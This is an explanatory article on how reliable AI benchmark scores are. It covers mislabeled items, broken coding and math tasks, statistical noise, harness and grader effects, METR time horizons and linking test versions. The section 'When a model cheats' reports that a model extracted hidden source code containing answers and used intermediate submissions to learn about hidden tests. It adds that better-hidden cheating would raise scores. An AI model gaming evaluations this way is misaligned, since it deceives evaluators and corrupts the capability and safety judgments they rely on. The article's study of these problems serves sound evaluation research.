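OpenAI needed at least six engineers for every task it audited. When many models have answered the same items, statistics can help reviewers decide which items to read first. Stronger models get a sound item right more often than weaker ones do. If the answer key is wrong, they are more likely to be marked wrong, because they are more likely to find the right answer.

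Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for this reversed pattern in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best and serve to test language-model judges and reward models, which are models that rate answers, often to guide the training of other models. The other three test science and mathematics. Land and Bikel used a version of item response theory with four parameters per item:

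P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models. The lower limit c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, about 0.25 if it guesses among four options. The upper limit d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key, which should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better, so that bad items would not distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. The difference between the two fits in average log-likelihood (a measure of how well a fit explains the answers) is the item's suspicion score:

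Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive value means that the answers are easier to explain if more capable models are less likely to choose the answer marked correct. An item that is merely hard should not get a positive value, because weak models do no better on it than strong ones.

Of the 874 items the method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label. For one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer key's preferred response claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Many other errors came from older datasets that benchmark makers had reused without correction.

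No human panel confirmed these rates. GPT-5.4 decided whether each label was right after weighing the judgments of several strong models. This is partly circular, because the method flags items on which strong models disagree with the key, and strong models then decide whether the key is wrong. If the leading models make the same mistake, both steps will count it as a fault in the item. By the same standard, the method caught about 710 faulty items and missed about 550 (3% of the roughly 18,000 it did not flag). A much simpler approach, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well at the top of the list, with 91.5% wrong labels in the first 200.

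The flagged items also raised suspicion about one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, while other reward models did so 38% of the time. Land and Bikel consider contamination and excessive tuning to the benchmark both plausible explanations, and the answers alone are not enough to distinguish them.

Audits of this kind need each model's answer to each item, which most benchmark makers do not release. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million such answers. But even complete data would not expose a coding task whose tests are too lenient if strong models pass it more often than weak ones, because the task would look like a sound item.

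### A replacement that lasted five months

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had checked the new test for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in the old one, and no model could recite a complete fix. But its announcement described no review of the new tasks like the one that had discredited the old ones. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, also adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the change as giving a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

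The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to it. Its author had used Claude to help audit 100 random tasks, and reported that many had tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task asks that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. The author also found tests that a correct solution would fail. In one project, the operator "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of", and the tests had been written around the bug.

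In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

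According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

OpenAI's figures also imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks they called broken. Lenient tests can explain some of these, but the engineers identified leniency as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The model must have passed at least 36 tasks with some other main fault, such as tests that were too strict or a prompt that left out requirements. It may have guessed, remembered or copied the missing details, or the engineers may have called some tasks broken that were only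 unfair.

### Why auditing only failures pushes scores up

An auditor who reads only failures can find tests that reject correct work, but will miss tests that accept incomplete work, because that work passes. Fixing the faults that such an audit finds therefore tends to raise scores.

Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the tasks in a 100-task test. The graders for ten tasks reject every solution, the graders for another ten accept every solution, and the other 80 tasks are sound. The model earns 48 points on the sound tasks and ten on the tasks that accept any solution, for a score of 58%. An auditor who reads only the failures finds the ten impossible tasks and removes them. The score becomes 58 out of 90, or 64%, which is further from the true 60%, even though every removal was correct.

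OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this weakness, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Its later audit of SWE-bench Pro looked for lenient tests, but reviewers had trouble agreeing on them. The engineers chose leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Both groups reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not count any faults it missed among the other 445.

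An audit can avoid this problem by sampling at random from all the tasks, whether or not models passed them, as the LessWrong audit did. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 30 tasks in a random sample of 100 are broken, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 40%. An auditor with a limited budget could still read every suspicious failure and add a random sample of the passes. For SWE-bench Verified, checking even a random 50 of the 362 unexamined tasks would have given some idea of how often its tests were too lenient.

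### The repair of FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later it released a corrected version, whose changelog lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3. Another 19 were corrected or removed in Tier 4, bringing the total to 147 of the original 350, or 42%. The corrected version has 338 problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical" and reported that the ranking of models was similar after the corrections but scores were higher across the board.

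For three systems, there are published scores from before and after the repair:

| System | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | about 35.4% | 72.5% |

The first "before" score comes from figures OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5.5. The others come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which took its later scores from a third-party leaderboard. The runs may have differed in ways other than the problems used. For instance, Google's system got its 48% without the computing limits that applied to other models.

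The repair accounts for almost all of the rise in GPT-5.5 Pro's score. Of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3, 172 needed no repair. If the model had solved 87.7% of those and got no credit for the other 128, it would have scored about 50% on the old version, close to its actual score of 52.4%.

Epoch AI's announcement describes a review of the whole benchmark, not just of failures, but scores still rose. Faults in this kind of test nearly always lower scores. The answers are long numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model that reasons correctly will almost never match a wrong answer key by luck. Correcting the key can only give the model points it already deserved. But some faults can raise scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI reports that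 the problem's author had not known about the preprint. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer was right would have missed this shortcut.

The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same because the same faulty problems lowered all their scores, but the gaps between them were less stable. On Tier 4, Google's system stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead shrank from about 13 points to 3, which is well within the range of chance with so few problems. Before the repair, GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 0.7 points on Tiers 1–3, a lead that correcting a few problems could reverse. So a company that had used the old scores to choose between a strong model and a much weaker one probably chose correctly. But as an estimate of the share of research-level problems GPT-5.5 could solve, its old score of 35% was too low by about half.

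Which models are rerun on a corrected problem also matters. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes faults in two problems, found during the evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. One fault was in the problem statement, so models had to attempt that problem again. Epoch AI reran only those that had already scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them gained a point. Weaker models would probably have failed anyway, but a rule like this can only widen the gap between strong models and weak ones.

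### When the auditor is also a competitor

OpenAI, which sells coding models, decided that two coding tests were no longer good enough to report. The Decoder pointed out a possible strategic motive in the first case, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are. A developer can also choose which tests to audit and when. If it audits only the tests on which it scores badly, every fault it reports may be real, but the faults in the tests on which it scores well will remain.

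Some of the evidence makes a purely self-serving explanation less likely. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified and first noticed the contamination in its own models. With its retraction in July, OpenAI admitted that it had recommended a bad replacement. The tasks are public, so anyone can look up the type-hint task and see that the function name is missing from the description. The LessWrong author had no competing model and had already rejected SWE-bench Pro. When reviewers with different interests reach the same conclusion about the same tasks, each reviewer's motives matter much less.

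Outsiders have less evidence to judge FrontierMath by, because they cannot check corrections to its private problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to all 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3 and to the solutions of 237. But Epoch AI made the corrections, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI could give outsiders more reason to trust the corrections by letting mathematicians with no ties to any AI developer inspect a random sample of the corrected problems under a confidentiality agreement.

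OpenAI's interest in coding tests goes beyond sales, because it also uses them in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding how dangerous a model might be and what safeguards it needs. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look weaker, which hurts sales but can also make the model look safer to release.

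## How much does a score change when nothing about the model has changed?

An unchanged model will not get the same score every time it takes a test, even if the test has no faulty items. The score depends on which items the makers chose, chance in the model's answers, the grader, and the software and hardware used to run the test. Some published figures also depend on a curve that researchers fit to the results. Running the model more times reduces the effect of chance in its answers, but it doesn't correct a faulty grader or an unsuitable curve, which can matter much more.

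### Chance in the items and in the answers

Suppose the N items in a test are a random sample of all the items its makers could have written, and a model solves a share p of them. The standard error is the typical distance between that score and the score the model would get on the whole population of items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error for a score of 80% on 500 items, the size of SWE-bench Verified, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. For a score of 75% on 43 items, the size of FrontierMath Tier 4, it is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 43) = 0.066, or 6.6 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true value in about 95% of samples. This range is 76.5% to 83.5% for the 500-item test and 62% to 88% for the 43-item test.

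The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 43 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that fails 6.7% of such items would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance p(1 − p) into two parts. Data noise arises because some items are harder than others and the makers could have drawn a different set. Prediction noise arises because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. With K runs per item, the standard error becomes

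SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

Two extreme cases show why the split matters. A model that always solves the same 400 of 500 items and always fails the other 100 has only data noise, so its standard error stays at 1.8 points even after ten runs. If a model instead has an 80% chance on every item, all its noise is prediction noise, and ten runs cut the standard error from 1.8 points to 0.6. Real models fall in between. Data noise doesn't matter if people care only about the particular items, as with a list of open mathematical problems.

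Randomness in a model's outputs can change its score by more than the gaps between leading models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. A score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs stayed above 1.5 points even with the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, set to zero. If a developer runs a new model once and reports a two-point gain, the gain may be due entirely to chance.

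### Related items

The simple formula treats items as independent. But tests often contain related items, such as five questions about one text, and a model that misreads the text will tend to miss all five. If items come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. For 500 items in groups of five with r = 0.5, that factor is 3, and the standard error of an 80% score rises from 1.8 points to 3.1.

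Repeated attempts at one item are also related, so ten attempts at each of 43 problems do not count as 430 independent results. An evaluator who enters N = 430 in the formula will report a standard error that is much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for such groups. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites that work for cases in which the corrected standard error is more than three times the uncorrected one.

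### Two models on the same items

When two models take the same test, much of the luck in the choice of items affects both. An evaluator can therefore compare them item by item, and the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when the models tend to solve the same items. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 380, a lead of 4 points. An evaluator who treats the two results as unrelated gets a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, so the lead could easily be chance. But suppose the item-level results show that A alone solved 50 items, B alone solved 30, and the models had the same result on the other 420. The standard error then falls to 1.8 points, and if the models were equally good, a lead this large would arise by chance about one time in forty.

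Wang found that this example is typical. Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of one model's own score. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a model near 50% must lead by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to rule out chance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per item lowers it to between 2 and 4. Readers of leaderboards that publish only total scores can make only unpaired comparisons.

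### Computers and harnesses

The formulas above assume that every run happens under the same conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports the effect of changing the limits on computing resources, a condition that few leaderboards mention. The company ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six different limits. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line test in the Artificial Analysis index. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

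Those 6 points reflect both fewer infrastructure errors and an easier test. Under the strictest limits, the system stopped any task that briefly used more memory than its specification allowed, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance made the test more stable, cutting these errors to 2.1%, but hardly changed the score because most of the interrupted attempts were failing anyway. Removing the limits raised the score by almost 4 more points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The test became easier because the model could now install large software packages and use methods that needed a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

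Changing the harness can change a score far more. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, published the model's results in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives Astra's score at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

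| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The measured benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 45 points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the low one, while in the Provider Adapter all six scores were so close to the maximum possible score that the test could barely distinguish them.

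Many reports, including an earlier one from TNW, compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models run in that harness, Astra leads by 55 points rather than 92. OpenAI's own figure of 38.3% for Sol also needs care, because it comes from the public set of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives Sol 13.3% on that set in the official harness, so the change of harness added 25 points.

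ARC Prize now reports two scores for a model, one using a common interface and one using the developer's own features. Both scores are correct, but a score is nearly useless for comparing models unless it is reported with the name of the harness.

### Grading code that fails silently

A model's score can change even when its answers have already been recorded. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes thirteen programs that score MMAD, a multiple-choice test for models that handle images. Eleven take the last matching letter in a model's response as its answer, and two take the first. The choice made no difference for the models the test was built for, but it changed a reasoning model's score by 9.5 points.

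A more serious case comes from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. On a simulated airline help desk, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for the test, which suggested that generality reduces accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grading code, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general agent often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. The code graded 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and recorded the other 49% as failures.

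Liu graded the missing conversations under the test's own rule, without running any agent again. The general agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking things up. These tasks count as solved whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, so not all of the gain reflects skill that the original score had missed. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard.

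Liu also regraded saved conversations from a related test, τ²-bench, with newer grading code. Four sets of results fell by 59 to 82 points because the code failed to recognise one agent's name and rebuilt the environment without the tools that agent had used. The program printed the new scores without reporting an error. A wrong score of 30% would have been harder to notice than a very low one.

### Replacing an AI grader

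Code cannot judge an essay or a research plan, so many tests use a language model as the grader. When the model's developer releases a new version, the test's makers have to decide whether to switch.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three such switches, and fixed their analysis plans before collecting the scores. They had the old and new versions of three open-weight models (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) score the same 348 research proposals, drawn from machine-learning conference submissions, using the same instructions. Switching to the new version changed 37% of the best-scoring 30% of proposals for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral.

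Some of that turnover would have happened without a switch, since the same grader's scores also vary from run to run. Zhang and Yang measured this variation by having each version score the proposals again. Switching to the new version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, beyond the turnover between runs of the same version. Most of Qwen's 37% was therefore noise, which a single round of grading would not have revealed.

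The three graders changed in different ways. The new Qwen mostly gave higher scores overall, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so adding a constant could not convert old scores into new ones. The new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals outside a reference set. Its scores no longer separated sound proposals from flawed ones, although its lists of defects still did and it wrote a specific explanation for each proposal.

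Switching graders can improve the grading and still make new scores incomparable with old ones. The reference set contained 12 proposals without known defects and 12 flawed ones. The new Qwen and Gemma graders separated these groups much more clearly than the old graders did. A test maker could reasonably prefer the new graders but would have to regrade the old submissions before comparing results.

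To catch such problems before a switch, Zhang and Yang propose a trial on about 48 reference items. If most scores fall on one value, the test maker should reject the new grader. If the ranking of the items changes more than it does between runs of the same version, the old submissions need new scores. If only the overall level has moved, adjusting the scores may be enough. The trial gave a useful warning when they applied it to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it understated the change. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the reference items and by 0.73 on the wider set of proposals. The study covers few switches and mostly one kind of text, and the Mistral grader's scores did not collapse onto one value when it reviewed code.

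Other evidence suggests that rankings of models change less than rankings of single documents when the grader changes. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did but ranked them in the same order. Up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. An agent's total score averages over many verdicts, so some of those flips cancel out, whereas each of Zhang and Yang's proposals was judged on a single score.

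A newer grader is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of human judgments and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. The latest version still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing appeared in reverse order.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

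A pass rate depends heavily on how many easy items a test contains. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a measure intended to have a clearer meaning. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. They paid professionals to do many of the tasks and recorded how long they took. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

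P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, and the researchers estimate h and β for each model. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles item response theory, except that an item's difficulty comes from human working time instead of from the models' answers.

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set P(success) equal to p and solve for t:

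t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's March 2026 fit for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and a slope of about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at a little over an hour.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depended strongly on which tasks of that length METR had included.

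### One model, horizons from 5 to 12 hours

In March 2026, after the discovery of a mistake in its software, METR published a study of how much its horizons depend on its own statistical choices. The software had included regularization, a penalty that favours small values of β and so flattens every curve. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

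The fitted curve can also distort scores, because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks and models occasionally fail them. The fitting method treats such a failure as very unlikely and flattens the whole curve to account for it. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Someone who looked only at the 50% horizon would conclude that the model had become worse, even though its results had only improved.

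METR therefore fitted other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The results for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave every model the same slope, so estimating a separate slope for each model may add more noise than information.

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. METR keeps most of its tasks private but has published about 15% of them. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Contamination could explain the difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other code-optimisation work. Almost all of the change came from a handful of long research-engineering tasks, including one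 on which Opus 4.6 scored 100% and its predecessor scored 0%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because their times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding further random errors to the times, recording how the horizons grew, and extending the trend back to zero error.

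| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The correction for human times is very rough, since the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR notes that most reasonable alternatives stay inside its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so the standard figure for Opus 4.6 is more likely too high than too low. Opus 4.6 was also the hardest case because it was the model closest to the limit of METR's tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours.

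Comparisons between models are more reliable than any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves all the models' horizons in the same direction, so they trusted the trend over time more than any one model's horizon. But the regularization mistake raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

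### When a model cheats

METR's choice of how to score cheating mattered much more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for earlier models. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

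| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The three figures come from the same attempts, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the evaluation is meant to measure the ability to solve tasks as intended. But it can understate that ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives a model the same credit for finding the answer in a hidden file as for doing days of engineering.

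METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures cannot be taken at face value. To judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

More runs would have narrowed the interval around each figure, but someone would still have had to decide how to score cheating attempts. Evaluators also have to find those attempts. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. A model that hid its cheating better would get a higher horizon under METR's usual rule.

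### Consistent scores can be wrong

If HAL had run its general agent a hundred times on the airline tasks, the average would have settled near 30%, with a very small standard error, because the grading code would have skipped about half the conversations every time. Statisticians separate these two kinds of error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Extra runs reduce the variance but not the bias. With a bias of 13 points and a standard error of 1.8, the typical total error is 13.1 points. Collecting enough data to cut the standard error to 0.2 would reduce the total error only to 13.0.

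Agreement between graders has the same weakness. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments with a questionnaire about hate speech. The models agreed well on the question about violence, at 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet a stronger answer did not always require a more hateful comment than a weaker one, so the models were not using the answer options as the ordered scale the designers intended.

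Graders can also be consistent because they no longer distinguish good work from bad. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a third of final submissions the same score three times in a row, largely because it was giving top marks. GPT-6 Luna did this for none of them.

Some reliability is still necessary, because a score that is mostly noise cannot correlate strongly with anything else. But a test maker who aims only for reliability can make a test worse, because the easiest way to get consistent grades is to drop the tasks on which graders disagree and keep those with a single checkable answer. In a test of software engineering, the dropped tasks may include judging whether a design will be easy to maintain, which is a large part of the job.

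## Can results from the old and the new version be compared?

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes. Six weeks later, after replacing version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, it published a figure of 320 minutes for the same model. The revision lowered the estimates for two releases of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Comparing an old figure for one model with a new figure for another therefore mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the tests.

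### Linking and equating

In educational testing, a link is any estimate of how scores on one version of a test correspond to scores on another. Equating is the strictest kind of link. After equating, a score of 60 means the same thing on both versions. Examination boards equate different sittings of an exam so that no student gains from an easier paper. Weaker links support fewer conclusions. For example, American colleges use tables that match SAT scores with ACT scores, but these two admission tests cover different material, so an applicant can do well on one and badly on the other.

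Equating scores from two versions of a test requires four conditions. The versions must measure the same construct. They must be equally reliable, because a less reliable version gives weak test-takers a better chance of a lucky high score and strong ones a greater risk of an unlucky low score. The conversion must be symmetrical, so that if 40 on the old version becomes 55 on the new one, 55 converts back to 40. The same conversion must also hold for every group of test-takers. If closed models lose five points on a new version of a coding test and open-weight models lose fifteen, a single conversion table will be wrong for at least one group.

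Makers often revise a test to make it more reliable. If they succeed, the condition about reliability prevents them from equating the new version with the old one in the strict sense. For most AI tests, the practical question is how good a weaker link between the versions is.

### Shared items and shared models

A linear link matches the average and the spread of the scores on the two versions:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

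Here x is a score on the old version and y is the corresponding score on the new one. The averages are μ_X and μ_Y, and the standard deviations are σ_X and σ_Y. The link matches a score one standard deviation above average on the old version to a score one standard deviation above average on the new one. Its slope is σ_Y / σ_X. If the slope is 1, converting a score means adding a constant, and if it is above 1, the new version spreads the models further apart.

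Solving the formula for x gives the same formula with the two versions swapped, so the link is symmetrical. An ordinary regression line is not symmetrical, because it pulls predictions towards the average. Suppose scores on the two versions have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8. Regression predicts that a model 10 points above average on the old version will be 8 points above average on the new one. A second regression, from new scores to old, turns those 8 points into 6.4 instead of the original 10.

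To estimate the averages and spreads, a test maker needs something both versions share. In a common-item design, a different group takes each version, but some items appear in both. Suppose last year's models averaged 60% on the old test and 50% on the shared items, while this year's models average 60% on the new test and 70% on the shared items. This year's models are stronger but got the same overall score, so the new test must be harder.

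The design fails if the shared items have become easier for a reason that does not apply to the rest. The shared items have had more time than the new ones to leak into training data. If this year's models have memorized some of them, the comparison will overstate how much the models have improved and how hard the new items are.

In a common-model design, the same models take both versions of the evaluation. This works better with AI models than with people, who get tired and learn from the first test. A model whose weights have been stored can take the second version years later, unchanged. But most leading models are available only through their developers, who eventually withdraw them.

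### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR changed both its tasks and its software. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, added 73 and updated 53, which left 102 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 unchanged. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could easily cheat on. For 26 of the updated tasks, METR revised its estimate of how long a skilled person needs, so a model's horizon could change even if its answers were the same. METR also moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

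Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. This narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the earlier 14, so the new version relies more on estimated task lengths.

METR's January table gives horizons on both versions for seven models:

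| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The order of the models is the same on both versions, but the short horizons fell and the long ones rose. A regression line through the seven pairs, on a logarithmic scale, is

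log₂(new) = 1.26 × log₂(old) − 1.53

The symmetrical formula gives almost the same slope, 1.27, because the two sets of horizons are closely correlated. On the regression line, a horizon of about 58 minutes stays the same, shorter ones shrink and longer ones grow. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 10 on version 1.0 differ by a factor of about 18 on version 1.1.

### How a steeper link speeds up progress

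A slope above 1 also makes progress look faster. Suppose the best horizon on the old version doubles every D days, so its base-2 logarithm rises by 1/D per day. If the link has slope b, the base-2 logarithm of the best horizon on the new version rises by b/D per day, and the doubling time becomes D/b days.

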